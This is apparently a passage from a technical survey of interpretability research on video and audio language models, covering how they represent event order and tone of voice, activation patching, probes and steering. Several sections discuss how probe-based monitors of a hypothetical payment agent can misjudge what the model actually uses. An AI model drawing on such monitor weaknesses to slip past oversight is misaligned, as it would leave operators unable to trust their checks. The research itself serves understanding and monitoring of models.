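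The information then moves into the text. In multiple-choice questions, it gathers in the middle layers at the words of the correct option, sometimes after passing through other words in the question, and moves from there to the last position. The probability of the correct answer rises sharply once this transfer is complete, at around layer 20. To test this account, the researchers kept only the connections in these stages, 42 percent of the total. Accuracy on one benchmark was 51.2 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for the full network and 40.1 percent with the same number of randomly chosen connections.

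In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) found much the same sequence in Qwen2.5-VL. Blocking attention between frames did the most damage near layer 10, and blocking attention from the question to the frames did the most damage near layer 15. They also divided the frames into four groups and let the question draw on only one. On multiple-choice questions, using only the first group lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 8 points, while using only the last typically lowered it by less than 2. This fits the forward-only rule, under which only the last group can draw on all the others.

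In the same study, removing every frame token from layer 20 onwards left accuracy almost unchanged on two benchmarks. A probe on the frame positions in those last layers may still detect the door, but the answer no longer depends on the states the probe reads.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked at what arrives in the text. They made eight-frame videos in which rendered objects appeared at different times, and recorded the hidden state at the word that named the object in the question. Let $\phi_l(o,t)$ be that state at layer $l$ for object $o$ at time $t$, and let $\bar\phi_l(o)$ be its average over all times. The temporal identifier for time $t$ is

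$$\Delta_l(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{o=1}^{N}\left[\phi_l(o,t)-\bar\phi_l(o)\right].$$

Subtracting the average removes most of what is specific to a mug or a chair, and averaging over $N$ objects removes more. The remaining direction represents early or late. In LLaVA-Video, the state for the word "before" was closer to the identifiers of early frames, and the state for "after" was closer to those of late frames.

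To test whether the model uses these directions, Kang and colleagues swapped hidden states between each clip and its reversed version. Swapping only the states at the object's name affected the answer mainly when done in the middle layers, where *Map the Flow* and *Causality Matters* also place the transfer from video to text. Adding a late identifier to the object's name pushed answers on natural videos towards "after", and adding an early one pushed them towards "before".

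The steering result is suggestive but not conclusive. Under the paper's formula, the added vectors can be five times as long as the hidden state itself, which may take the model far from its ordinary operation. In parallel experiments on left and right, random vectors of the same length reversed about 30 percent of answers, while the identifiers reversed about 64 percent. The direction of the vectors therefore mattered, but part of the effect came from their length. The experiments also used simple questions and models of at most 14 billion parameters.

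### Frame order and position codes

Both the forward-only mask and the position code can give a transformer the order of the frames, including that the shut door came first. The position code is a number attached to each token that changes how strongly attention connects it to other tokens. If the transformer had neither the mask nor the code, attention would treat the frames as an unordered set.

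Shi and colleagues tested the effects of time codes and frame order separately. Reversing the time codes while keeping the frames in order lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.1 to 1.8 points, whereas reversing the frames while keeping the codes in order lowered it by as much as 15.5 points. They concluded that models get information about order mainly from the forward-only structure of attention and that position codes for video contribute little.

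*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* shows that this conclusion does not hold for every model. The experiment reversed the frames but left the codes in their original order, then checked whether the model reported the reversed event or the original one. The table gives results for questions about which way an object moves, where guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Reports reversed motion when frames and codes agree | Reports reversed motion when codes stay forward | Reports original motion when codes stay forward |
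|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63% | 61% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2 4B | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2 8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

Qwen3-VL follows the frames it receives, whereas Molmo2, an open model for images and video, follows the code attached to each frame so closely that changing the codes alone reverses its report. This is almost inevitable in Molmo2 because its visual tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so the codes are nearly the only thing that orders them. If the frames are reordered but keep their original codes, the network receives almost the same information as from the original clip.

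A third model, PerceptionLM, has the forward-only mask but simpler position codes than Qwen3-VL, and its results fall between those of the other two models. The mask alone therefore does not determine which source a model relies on. The Qwen Omni models have the same kind of mask and time codes as Qwen3-VL, so they would probably rely on the frames too, but these experiments did not include them.

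The study's patching experiments help show when the process happens. Copying states from an unshuffled run into the first layers repairs the answers almost completely, but this more or less restores the original input. A more informative test copies them only into the second half of the network. In Qwen3-VL, this recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy in the smaller version and three quarters in the larger one. Information must therefore still be passing from the frames to the text after the midpoint, which is compatible with the finding that the frames become dispensable later.

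A linear probe identified a frame's place in the sequence with 27 percent accuracy early in the smaller Qwen3-VL and 84 percent by layer 20, so the network builds a readable code for order in its middle layers instead of simply carrying one from the input. When the researchers reversed the position codes and left the frames alone, the accuracy of a probe trained on normal runs fell by about 65 points, while the model's own accuracy fell by only 5. The model evidently uses other representations of order to answer questions, so a monitor using this probe would indicate that the model had lost track of the order when it could still answer most of them.

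All four studies support the broad account that the network works out the order of frames by comparing them in its early and middle layers, then passes the result to the text, where the answer forms. The final layer does not simply read a label for order off each frame. The studies disagree about whether the sequence of frames or the position codes guide the comparison, and this differs between models.

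### Missing or suppressed evidence

When a model gives the same answer for videos of a door opening and a door closing, either it never represented the difference or it did but failed to use it. A probe can detect only the second fault, where the hidden states contain the right information but the answer is wrong, so the first fault needs a different monitor.

Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, argue for suppression. They ran 50 clips forwards and backwards and compared the hidden states at the last position before the answer:

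$$\hat\tau_l=\frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{fwd}}-h_l^{\text{rev}}\rVert}{\lVert h_l^{\text{fwd}}\rVert}.$$

In three models, this difference peaked in the middle-to-late layers and then shrank towards the output. The peak was much smaller when the question was whether the scene was indoors, or whether a week has seven days. Blocking the last position from attending to earlier positions did the most damage around the peak. When the researchers added the difference between the two runs at the peak back into later layers, the models did better on questions about time.

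This improvement is the strongest evidence because the added vector came from the model's own processing of the clip and its reversal. The peak is harder to interpret because reversing a clip changes the correct answer to the temporal questions but not to the control questions. Some of the difference at the peak may therefore come from the model preparing "yes" in one run and "no" in the other, rather than from representing the order of events. A control question that requires attention to order but has the same answer in both directions would distinguish between these explanations.

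In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, the direction probe's accuracy also falls, from 73.1 percent at the vision encoder to 53.0 percent at the last layer of the language model. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the encoder probe received the complete sequence of vectors, while the probes inside the language model received only the last visual token. A fairer starting point is layer 3, where the probe on that token reached 66.2 percent. The decline from there doesn't prove that the model suppresses the information, because by the last layers useful information has usually moved from the frames to the text. The study's strongest evidence comes from the models' behaviour, as they describe reversed videos as if they were playing forwards.

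Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SPOD*, make the most explicit claim that temporal evidence is present but suppressed. Their method takes the average hidden state $H_i$ of each frame at a fairly deep layer and computes weighted differences between neighbours,

$$\delta_i=w_i\,(H_i-H_{i-1}),$$

with larger weights $w_i$ for frames that stand out from the rest or receive more attention from the question. It finds the few directions that account for most of these differences. At the last layer, it then makes the part of the hidden state along those directions 20 percent larger and halves another part, which Lin and colleagues associate mainly with static content such as objects and backgrounds. The model needs no retraining and only one run.

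The method raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's score on a scene-ordering test from 59.2 to 68.2 percent. Strengthening only the first part gave 61.7 percent and weakening only the second gave 59.8, so most of the gain came from doing both. The 72-billion-parameter version improved less, from 84.0 to 85.7 percent, and seems to already use much of what the smaller model suppresses.

These results show that information already in the hidden states can improve answers about time, but not that this information is about order. Suppose each frame of the door clip had the same hidden state whether the clip played forwards or backwards. Reversing the clip would then change the sign of every difference $\delta_i$ but leave the directions, and therefore the correction, the same. In practice the states differ somewhat because later frames draw on earlier ones, but the method never marks which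 way along a direction is forwards. It picks out what changes in a clip, which may be enough to help a model that otherwise describes only the opening scene.

*Map the Flow* contains evidence for the opposite view. When the model chose the wrong one of two opposite actions, information still moved from video to text in the usual way. The errors seemed to arise earlier, in the model's representation of the video, either from misleading comparisons between frames or from reliance on static content.

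These studies suggest that both faults occur and that the kind of event matters. The direction of a subtle physical movement can be missing because the encoder or the adapter never passed it on in usable form. The order of two distinct scenes is more likely to be present but underused. Models also tend to answer as if events happened in their usual order. When *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* tested seven models on reversed clips, 59 to 75 percent of the errors made by six of them matched the clip played forwards, compared with about 37 percent expected from random errors. Shown a construction video in reverse, models described the building as going up.

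### The order of events in the recorded call

Suppose the customer nods at minute five of the call and the price appears on a shared screen at minute six. The nod cannot mean the customer accepts the price. An agent that reverses the two events might count the nod as approval, and the bias towards familiar sequences could encourage that mistake because people usually nod after seeing a price.

A monitor can establish the order of events without relying on the model's representation of time, because every visual token comes from a known moment in the recording. If a probe for nodding fires on tokens from minute five and a probe for prices fires on tokens from minute six, the nodding came first. This method requires only reliable recognition and, for longer actions, features that stay active throughout the action.

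Finding out whether the model represented that order is harder. The operator could append a question that names both events and read the hidden states at "nod" and "price" in the middle layers, where Kang and colleagues found their identifiers. If the operator had kept the model's attention data from the call, the model would not have to process the call again, because the states at the recording's positions do not depend on what comes later. The result would show what the model can work out about the order when asked, but not whether the order affected the decision about the payment.

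To test that, the operator could swap the two passages, run the call again with the original question, and see whether the answer changes. The operator would also have to change the written timestamps, since Qwen3.5-Omni puts them into the sequence as text. In Qwen3-VL, correcting the timestamps on shuffled frames recovered 6 to 9 points of accuracy, while correcting the position codes recovered 1 to 3. A model could therefore use the written times to order events that are a minute apart, even if it compares the frames badly.

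The main uncertainty is whether these results hold for longer videos. These experiments on order used clips of a few dozen frames at most, and often eight or sixteen, while the ten-minute call has 600 at one frame per second. Eight frames spread across the call would be more than a minute apart and would probably miss the nod. The experiments also analysed only the pictures, so they provide no direct evidence about whether a model can tell if the off-camera remark came before or after something on screen.

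## Building controlled comparisons for sound

A reversed video clip makes a clean comparison because it contains the same frames as the original. Speech played backwards is unintelligible, so researchers testing whether a sound influenced an answer need another way to make a matched pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under study. Suppose the payment agent answers "no" when the off-camera remark is sarcastic and "yes" when it is sincere, but the sincere version is also louder. The difference in loudness, rather than the sarcasm, could have changed the answer.

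### Changing one word in a text

Matched pairs of text prompts are easy to write. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses pairs with the same number of tokens but different correct answers, so a state from any position in one prompt can be copied to the same position in the other. The paper compares this method with adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. In a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name, noise cut the probability of that name from 0.481 to 0.129. Noise requires no second prompt, but it can give the model inputs unlike any real text. It also doesn't favour a particular wrong answer, whereas swapping a word lets researchers compare two specific answers.

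*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying also matters. Copying states from the original run into the altered run shows which states are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from the altered run into the original shows which are necessary for it. The results can differ if, for example, two positions both record the tone of a remark. Restoring either one may then repair the answer, while damaging only one may change nothing.

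Text examples are also hard to align when they vary in length. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes two common solutions: generating every example from one template, or matching only positions that play the same role, such as a person's name or the last token. Both are harder to apply to speech.

### What else changes in speech

Suppose a speaker says "closed stations" in one recording and "open stations" in another. If "closed" lasts 0.48 seconds and "open" lasts 0.36, Qwen2-Audio represents them with 12 and 9 tokens. Every later sound then comes three positions later in the "closed" recording, so copying a state from one run to the same position in the other may replace a vowel with a consonant.

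Changing the tone has similar effects even when the words stay the same. *Causal Prosody Mediation for Text-to-Speech* (2026) presents a causal model in which text and emotion both affect the duration, pitch and energy of speech. An actor who makes a sentence angrier will usually change all three, so the angry version differs from the calm one in length and loudness as well as emotion.

Researchers have used several substitutes for the one-word swap:

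| Second input | Do positions line up? | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Silence of the same length | Yes | Everything in the recording |
| The same input with noise on chosen tokens | Yes | The content of those tokens, plus the artificial noise |
| A synthesised sentence with one word changed | Only if the durations match | One fact, and the sound of the changed word |
| The same speaker and sentence in another tone | Rarely | Emotion or intonation, with duration, pitch and loudness |
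| The same recording with or without a contradictory text | In the recording, if it comes first | The written claim |
| The same recording with another question | In the recording, if it comes first | What the model has to look for |

### Silence and the causal-tracing study

In their causal-tracing study of March 2026, Chen and colleagues compared each recording with a silent clip of the same length, which produces the same number of audio tokens, so all positions line up. They also argue that silence contains no information about the attribute under study and avoids artificial inputs that could make the model hallucinate. Their recovery rate measures how much of the recording's effect on the answer returns when they copy states from the original run into the silent one.

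Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "angry", a probability of 0.80 with the recording, 0.20 with silence and 0.65 after patching. The recovery rate is

$$RR=\frac{0.65-0.20}{0.80-0.20}=0.75,$$

so the copied states restored three quarters of the probability that the recording had added.

The researchers asked DeSTA2, DeSTA2.5, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral about animal sounds and about speakers' emotion, gender and language. In one set of tests, they copied the states of the whole text prompt at a single layer. In the other, they copied the states at one prompt position at a time.

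Voxtral reached its maximum recovery earlier than the Qwen and DeSTA models, particularly for emotion and gender. In the Qwen models, recovery rose late, at around layers 18 to 31, which suggests that the prompt had not picked up usable information from the sound before then. Chen and colleagues conclude more broadly that these models process sound and text independently through most of their depth. However, the early layers may have been doing important processing at the audio positions, which the experiment did not alter.

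Chen and colleagues call the last position before the answer, where recovery was highest, an information bottleneck. The method partly guarantees this result, because the model computes its answer from the last position's final state, so copying that state at the top layer restores the answer wherever the information came from. How early the effect begins and whether it also appears at other positions are more informative. With animal sounds, the Qwen models had a smaller peak in the middle layers at the words listing the possible answers, and the DeSTA and Voxtral models had one there for language.

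An angry clip differs from a silent one in emotion, but also in the words, the speaker's gender, the language and whether anyone is speaking at all. States that encode only the presence of a voice could therefore contribute to recovery on an emotion question. Comparing angry and happy versions of the same sentence would largely remove this ambiguity.

The rules for excluding clips cause a further problem. Chen and colleagues dropped any clip that the model got wrong when given the recording or right when given silence. This makes the recovery rate meaningful, but if a model always answers "male" when given silence, the rule removes every male speaker, and the gender results for that model describe only how it recognises women.

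### Noise in pictures and in speech

Controlled comparisons are easier to build for images than for sound because two pictures of the same size usually produce the same number of tokens, and each token corresponds to a place in the picture. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to every visual token, with a spread three times that of the clean tokens, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then restored one component at a time and measured how far the model moved back towards the right answer.

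Replacing an image with noise removes everything in it, just as silence does to a recording, so neither can isolate a single attribute. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses a closer equivalent of the one-word swap by patching between an original bar chart and a counterfactual one with a different correct answer. This kind of comparison is harder to record in speech, because a speaker can't change one word or the tone as precisely as software can redraw one bar.

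Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, applied targeted noise to speech in SpiritLM, a model that processes text and discrete speech codes in one sequence. They used synthesised prompts such as "The capital of Italy is". To damage only the subject, they located it with forced alignment, which matches each part of a transcript to a time range in the recording, and then converted that range into token positions. The clean and noised runs stay aligned because both use the same utterance.

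With text, the effects were strong and clustered around the subject, almost exactly as in the text model SpiritLM is built on. With speech, they were much weaker and more spread out, although some effect remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues could not tell whether the model recalls facts differently from speech or whether their mapping between words and speech tokens was too imprecise. The effects may also be weaker because a spoken name covers many tokens, so restoring one of them repairs only part of the name.

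### Synthesised sentences and the conflict circuits

Cho and colleagues came closest to reproducing the one-word swap in speech in *Who Wins the Conflict?* Their sentence pairs differ in one fact:

| Swap | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | Closed stations | Open stations |
| Negation | The attorney didn't recommend it | The attorney recommended it |
| Number | Married three times | Married two times |
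| Time | Laughing all day | Laughing all week |

A speech synthesiser read both versions. To get equal token counts, the researchers had a language model propose alternative sentences with the same meaning, and they slightly adjusted the speaking rate and the silence at the end. They discarded pairs that still didn't match, which left 246 to 367 spoken pairs per swap for each of their two models.

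Even when two recordings have the same number of tokens, their words may not line up. If "closed" takes three more tokens than "open" and extra silence at the end makes up the difference, the words after it and before the silence are still three positions apart. This may blur the results for sound, and may partly explain why the audio circuits needed more components than the text circuits to recover the same performance.

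Patching every attention head and neuron separately would take too many runs, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. They gave each component $v$ the score

$$S(v)=\left(a_v^{\text{clean}}-a_v^{\text{cf}}\right)^{\top}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_{a_v}F(\tilde e_k),\qquad \tilde e_k=e^{\text{cf}}+\frac{k}{K}\left(e^{\text{clean}}-e^{\text{cf}}\right).$$

The first factor measures how much the component's activation $a_v$ differs between the original and the altered ("counterfactual") sentence. The second measures how strongly a small change in that activation would move $F$, the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The method averages this sensitivity over $K=5$ blends of the two inputs, whose vectors are written as $e$. A component scores highly only if its activation differs between the two versions and the answer is sensitive to that difference. Blending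 involves subtracting one input from the other position by position, so the two recordings need the same number of tokens.

The resulting circuits contain 20 percent of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10 percent in Ultravox. To test them, the researchers gave every other component its activations from the altered sentence. Those components were still running, and both versions contain a voice reading nearly the same sentence. The circuit is therefore the part of the network that distinguishes "open" from "closed", and much of what the model needs to understand speech may lie outside it.

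In Qwen2-Audio, the text and audio circuits shared almost no components at the positions containing the fact, but they overlapped heavily at the question and the answer. Swapping the text and audio parts at the question or the answer preserved performance, but swapping them at the fact reduced it nearly to chance. Ultravox had much more overlap at the fact but otherwise behaved similarly. The models thus process text and audio differently at first, then in largely interchangeable ways.

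### When the transcript contradicts the voice

Cho and colleagues then gave the models a recording of one version and a transcript of the other. Ultravox followed the transcript in 56 to 66 percent of cases. Qwen2-Audio's preference for text depended heavily on the order of the prompt. It followed the transcript in about 70 percent of cases when the transcript came last, but in only 47 to 50 percent when the recording came last.

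To find the cause, the researchers replaced each circuit's activations with average values. The table shows how often the models then followed the sound.

| Model and swap | Intact | Without text circuit | Without audio circuit | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, adjective | 33% | 82% | 13% | 45% |
| Qwen2-Audio, negation | 40% | 67% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen2-Audio, number | 44% | 85% | 13% | 45% |
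| Qwen2-Audio, time | 37% | 79% | 16% | 50% |
| Ultravox, adjective | 37% | 92% | 4% | 39% |
| Ultravox, negation | 22% | 81% | 6% | 44% |
| Ultravox, number | 18% | 95% | 0% | 35% |
| Ultravox, time | 36% | 93% | 1% | 40% |

The experiment by Cho and colleagues shows that the model can answer from the sound, but not what happens to the audio information when the model follows the transcript instead. Averaging away the text circuit at the transcript's positions has much the same effect as deleting the fact that contradicts the recording, and a model without that fact would naturally follow the recording. The result therefore does not establish their conclusion that the text circuit actively suppresses audio information that is still intact.

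*Beyond Text Following* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point. The researchers kept the recording fixed and removed only the contradictory text, in five models including Qwen3-Omni. The models gave the answer supported by the sound in 18.0 percent of cases with the text and 76.6 percent without it. The researchers then copied states from the run without the text into the run with it, matching positions by role because the prompts had different lengths. Copying the state at the last position repaired 81 percent of the errors they tested, while copying the states at the audio positions repaired none.

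The zero is less informative than it looks because the recording comes before the text in the paper's example prompt. The forward-only rule therefore prevents the text from affecting the audio positions, so their states are the same in both runs and copying them changes nothing.

A probe gives more direct evidence that the audio information survives. In Qwen2-Audio, Gao and colleagues decoded the correct vocal sound, such as a cough or a sigh, from late hidden states with about 89 percent accuracy, with or without the contradictory text. But when they trained a probe on one condition and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to 8.7 percent. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give, and contradictory text usually makes that answer wrong. A monitor trained only on recordings without misleading text could fail in the same way if, for example, the meeting notes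 contained a false claim that the customer had approved the payment.

Researchers can also keep the recording the same and change the question. *From Semantics to Readout* (2026) did this with 100 pairs of questions about when different events occur in the same clip. In a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, copying the states at the words naming the event from one question into the other moved the predicted start time towards the copied event in the early and middle layers. Copying the state at the last position had this effect only in the final layers. This comparison isolates how a question selects an event, but it cannot show how the model represents the sound itself.

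### Do multimodal models have circuits?

Work on images adds to the evidence against Agarwal's claim that multimodal models have nothing like circuits. Liu and colleagues found circuits in all five image models they studied. Weakening one group of components reduced false reports of objects by up to 76 percent and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

These circuits can be large. Liu and colleagues treated each layer as two components, attention and the feed-forward network, and found circuits containing between 36 and 75 percent of a model's components. Dividing the model more finely might give a smaller share, but circuits of this size would be hard for a person to inspect.

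Agarwal's point about interactions between inputs also still partly holds. Cho and colleagues identified the text and audio circuits separately, each from one kind of input. After both were removed, Ultravox still followed the transcript more often than the sound, so these circuits don't fully explain how the model chooses between the two. Cho and colleagues also identified the audio circuits using synthesised English sentences with two answer options, and did not study tone of voice.

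### The same speaker in a different tone

Recordings of one actor saying the same sentence in different emotions hold the speaker and the words fixed. To avoid aligning the recordings, researchers usually copy only the state at the last position, which exists in every run. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) takes the replacement state from a different clip with the same label. Copying only the last position can show that the state there carries the emotion into the answer, but not which part of the recording the emotion came from.

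Copying a model's states at every position from one recording to another can give contradictory results. *Represented but Ignored* includes such a test with Phi-4-MM, an audio-language model that had to tell questions from statements. Copying only the last position from a question into a statement raised the log-odds of "question" by 1.69, and copying from a statement into a question lowered them by 1.80. Copying all positions raised the log-odds in both directions, by 3.19 and 1.65 respectively, so even states from a statement made "question" more likely. Misaligned positions are a plausible cause, but copying all positions also replaced far more of the model's computation than copying one.

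Recordings of the same actor saying the same words still contain other cues. In Audio-Flamingo-3, another model in that study, the features that contributed most to distinguishing questions from statements weakly tracked the clip's length rather than its pitch.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, tested how far acoustic cues such as loudness explain the detection of emotion. Loudness alone separated several pairs of emotions in their recordings, but making every clip equally loud changed a probe's accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. After they removed everything that twenty acoustic measurements could predict, accuracy was still between 35 and 75 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The probe was therefore using more than the measured cues, though not necessarily emotion alone.

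### A matched pair for the recorded call

To test the payment agent, a researcher could replace the sarcastic "yes, go ahead" at minute seven with a sincere one recorded in the same voice. If the sincere version lasts 1.5 seconds instead of two, Qwen3-Omni will produce about 19 tokens for it instead of 25, and the rest of the call will shift about six positions earlier. Adding half a second of background noise after the remark would realign the two versions.

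The researcher could then copy all 25 positions as one block. The words needn't line up, because the whole remark moves together. If the answer changes, the remark caused the change, though the test would not show which syllable mattered. The encoder mixes neighbouring sounds, so a slightly wider block would also capture the remark's effects on neighbouring positions.

Recording several sincere versions of the remark would help to separate the effect of sarcasm from other differences. One version could match the original's loudness and another its length. A speech synthesiser with separate controls for duration, pitch and energy could match the timing exactly, but slow delivery may be part of what makes the remark sarcastic. If the agent changes its answer for all the sincere versions, loudness or speed alone is unlikely to explain the change. Replacing the remark with silence would test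 only whether the answer depends on someone speaking at minute seven.

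## Tone of voice that is encoded but not used

Suppose the payment agent answers "yes" to both the sarcastic and the sincere version of the call, although a probe on its hidden states distinguishes the two remarks almost every time. The agent may have known about the sarcasm and ignored it, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because "know" can mean three different things.

The tone is decodable if an outside classifier, or probe, can recover it from the model's hidden states. It is represented if those states hold it in a form that the model's later layers can read. It is used if the model's answer depends on it. An operator who confuses decodable with used may see the probe detect sarcasm, assume that the agent has taken it into account, and let the payment through. The operator may also wrongly credit the agent with understanding tone when it answers "no" only because the call never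 mentioned an invoice number.

Benchmark scores cannot show whether a model lost a vocal cue, misinterpreted it or left it unused, because an answer that misses the cue looks the same in all three cases. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces 43.3 percent of errors in situational dialogue to misread vocal cues, but this figure does not distinguish among the three.

### From the recording to the late layers

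*Represented but Ignored* (August 2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In a perception failure, the encoder or adapter does not pass on the tone. In an interpretation failure, the language model's states favour the wrong category, so that a question registers as a statement. In underuse, the states favour the right category but the answer does not fully reflect it.

The study looked for these failures in Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-MM, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. It used recordings in which the words stay the same or nearly the same while the delivery changes. For intonation, 72 speakers read sentences such as "He is on the lilo" both as statements and as questions. For emotion, actors read neutral phrases in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. The study excluded any set of recordings that a model had been trained on.

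They first trained linear probes on the vectors each adapter passes to the language model. On two emotion sets, CREMA-D and ESD, the probes reached 0.79 to 0.92 accuracy for Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio-Flamingo-3, where guessing would give 0.25. DeSTA2.5-Audio had been trained on both sets, but on a third, VESUS, its probe reached 0.72, about the same as for the other two models. Only Phi-4-MM showed a perception failure. On CREMA-D, probes decoded emotion with 0.84 accuracy midway through its encoder but only 0.54 after the adapter, no better than in an untrained copy of the network.

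Next came the language model. The researchers asked each model directly about the tone and applied the logit lens to the last position before the answer. Their score compares two groups of words, such as "question" and "asking" against "statement" and "stating":

$$m=\log\sum_{w\in W_+}e^{z_w}-\log\sum_{w\in W_-}e^{z_w},$$

where $z_w$ is the logit of word $w$. In eight of eleven combinations of model and recordings, this score separated the categories with an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00 at the best layer, which was always a late one. The three weak results were both of Phi-4-MM's emotion tests and Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS.

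The lens is a stricter test than a probe, because it uses the model's own output layer, though it still misses anything that corresponds to no word. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks the clips, so the study also measured how much a linear classifier $\mathcal V$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$ when it has the hidden state $h$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h).$$

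Four equally common emotions carry two bits of uncertainty, and the states with strong emotion codes reduced it by 1.49 to 1.75 bits. For intonation, three of the models removed only 0.23 to 0.41 of one bit, so the evidence that they distinguish questions from statements is much weaker than it appears from the AUROC.

### How much reaches the answer

To find out how much the models used, the study compared three inputs: a bare transcript, the recording, and a transcript with the tone written in, such as "(with anger)". It then calculated how far the recording moved the model from the bare transcript towards the written cue:

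$$\text{recovery}=\frac{R_{\text{audio}}-R_{\text{transcript}}}{R_{\text{cue}}-R_{\text{transcript}}}.$$

$R$ is recall, the share of clips with a given tone that the model labels correctly. Audio-Flamingo-3 had a recall of 0.207 from ESD transcripts, 0.680 from the recordings and 0.991 with the written cue, so the recordings recovered 60 percent of the available range. The results on the three main sets were:

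| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24%, weak internal signal |
| Phi-4-MM | 31% | 23%, lost before the language model | 16%, lost before the language model |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | Excluded | 59% |

The seven entries without a note, other than the 92 percent and the excluded set, are the cases of underuse. In these, the internal signal was strong, but the answers fell short of those given with the written cue. That cue is a demanding standard because it practically states the answer. The paper acknowledges that a model that simply gives sound less weight than words would show the same shortfall.

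DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" to every clip, even though its hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly. *Represented but Ignored* calls this complete underuse, but its patching results suggest that intonation probably had a large effect on the model's scores, and that a strong lean towards "statement" kept it from changing the answer. Copying the state before the answer from a question into a statement raised the log-odds of "question" by 7.15, far more than in the other three models. If, for example, the log-odds of "question" were −2 for every question and −9 for every statement, the AUROC would be 1, but the model would always answer "statement" because both values are negative. A monitor that compared answer probabilities would detect an influence that a monitor of answers alone would miss.

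### What the edits restore

The study then tested whether changing the late-layer state changes the answer. It steered each model by adding $\alpha$ times the average difference between the states for, for example, angry and neutral clips to the state before the answer. This moved the scores towards the intended answer in all eighteen combinations of model and contrast. Copying states between opposite clips also always had the predicted effect in both directions, while the same swap at the first layer did almost nothing. The rest of the network therefore responds to the late-layer signal, which is not just a pattern that an outside classifier finds.

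In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry CREMA-D clips that the model called angry rose from 37 to 100 percent at $\alpha=2$. A model that called every clip angry would also score 100 percent, so this result alone does not show a complete repair. The researchers stress that their edits push answers in one direction and do not selectively restore the right one. At the strengths needed for full recovery, some neutral clips also changed to "angry", which is unsurprising because the edit adds the same vector to every clip. The added vector was also large, at about 37 percent of the length of a typical hidden state.

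An edit built from each recording's own states is a fairer test of whether the model had unused information about that recording. Yang and colleagues made such an edit in *AudioLens* by feeding earlier states into deeper layers, and it improved accuracy, which pushing every recording towards the same label would not reliably do. They demonstrated the gain only for animal sounds in DeSTA2, the weakest of their twelve combinations of model and attribute.

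*Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* offers broader evidence of the same kind. It measured how much attention each of the 1,024 attention heads in Qwen2-Audio pays to the sound from the last position of the prompt, and picked the 20 heads whose attention best predicted whether the answer was right or wrong. It then ran each recording and a silent clip of equal length, and added the difference between the two runs to the final state:

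$$h^{*}=h_{\text{final}}+\beta\sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\bigl(h_\ell^{\text{audio}}-h_\ell^{\text{silence}}\bigr).$$

The weights $w_\ell$ are larger for layers that contain many of the selected heads. Accuracy on a general audio benchmark rose from 49.2 to 57.3 percent, and accuracy on its speech questions rose by 14 points. When layers were chosen using random heads instead, accuracy rose by only about two points. R1-AQA, a related model with extra training on audio questions, improved from 64.5 to 69.4 percent.

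The combined attention of the selected heads also works as a "listening" score. It was higher for questions where replacing the recording with silence changed the answer, which makes it one of the few internal signals that researchers have checked against whether the model actually uses the audio. For the payment agent, though, a high score would indicate only that the recording mattered. An agent that took "yes, go ahead" literally could also score high, because the words are part of the recording too.

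### Where the tone is found, and when

When a model in *AudioLens* answered wrongly, the correct label often faded in the deeper layers. Part of this pattern follows from how *AudioLens* sorted the clips. It counts a clip as wrong when the correct label does not come first at the last layer, so the curve for wrong answers has to end at zero. The evidence that the deeper layers may degrade good information is how high the curve rises before that.

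The study also estimated the layer at which each model settles an attribute by averaging layer numbers, weighted by how far each layer's accuracy exceeds guessing. Gender came earliest, around layers 24 to 26, and emotion last, around layers 29 to 31. Attributes that a model settled earlier tended to have higher accuracy, perhaps because more layers remained to work with them. Four attributes per model is weak evidence for a general rule, and in the two Qwen models the correlation was significant only when gender was excluded.

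A masking experiment is more useful for deciding where to put a monitor. When Yang and colleagues prevented the last position from attending to the sound, accuracy usually dropped markedly, even though earlier words of the prompt, such as "emotion", could still attend to it. The models evidently take much of the information they use from the recording as they answer. These prompts ended with "The speaker's emotion is", whereas the payment agent's prompt is about an approval, so its last position may never take in the tone. A strong late-layer signal in response to a question about tone therefore does not show that the same signal is present without such a question.

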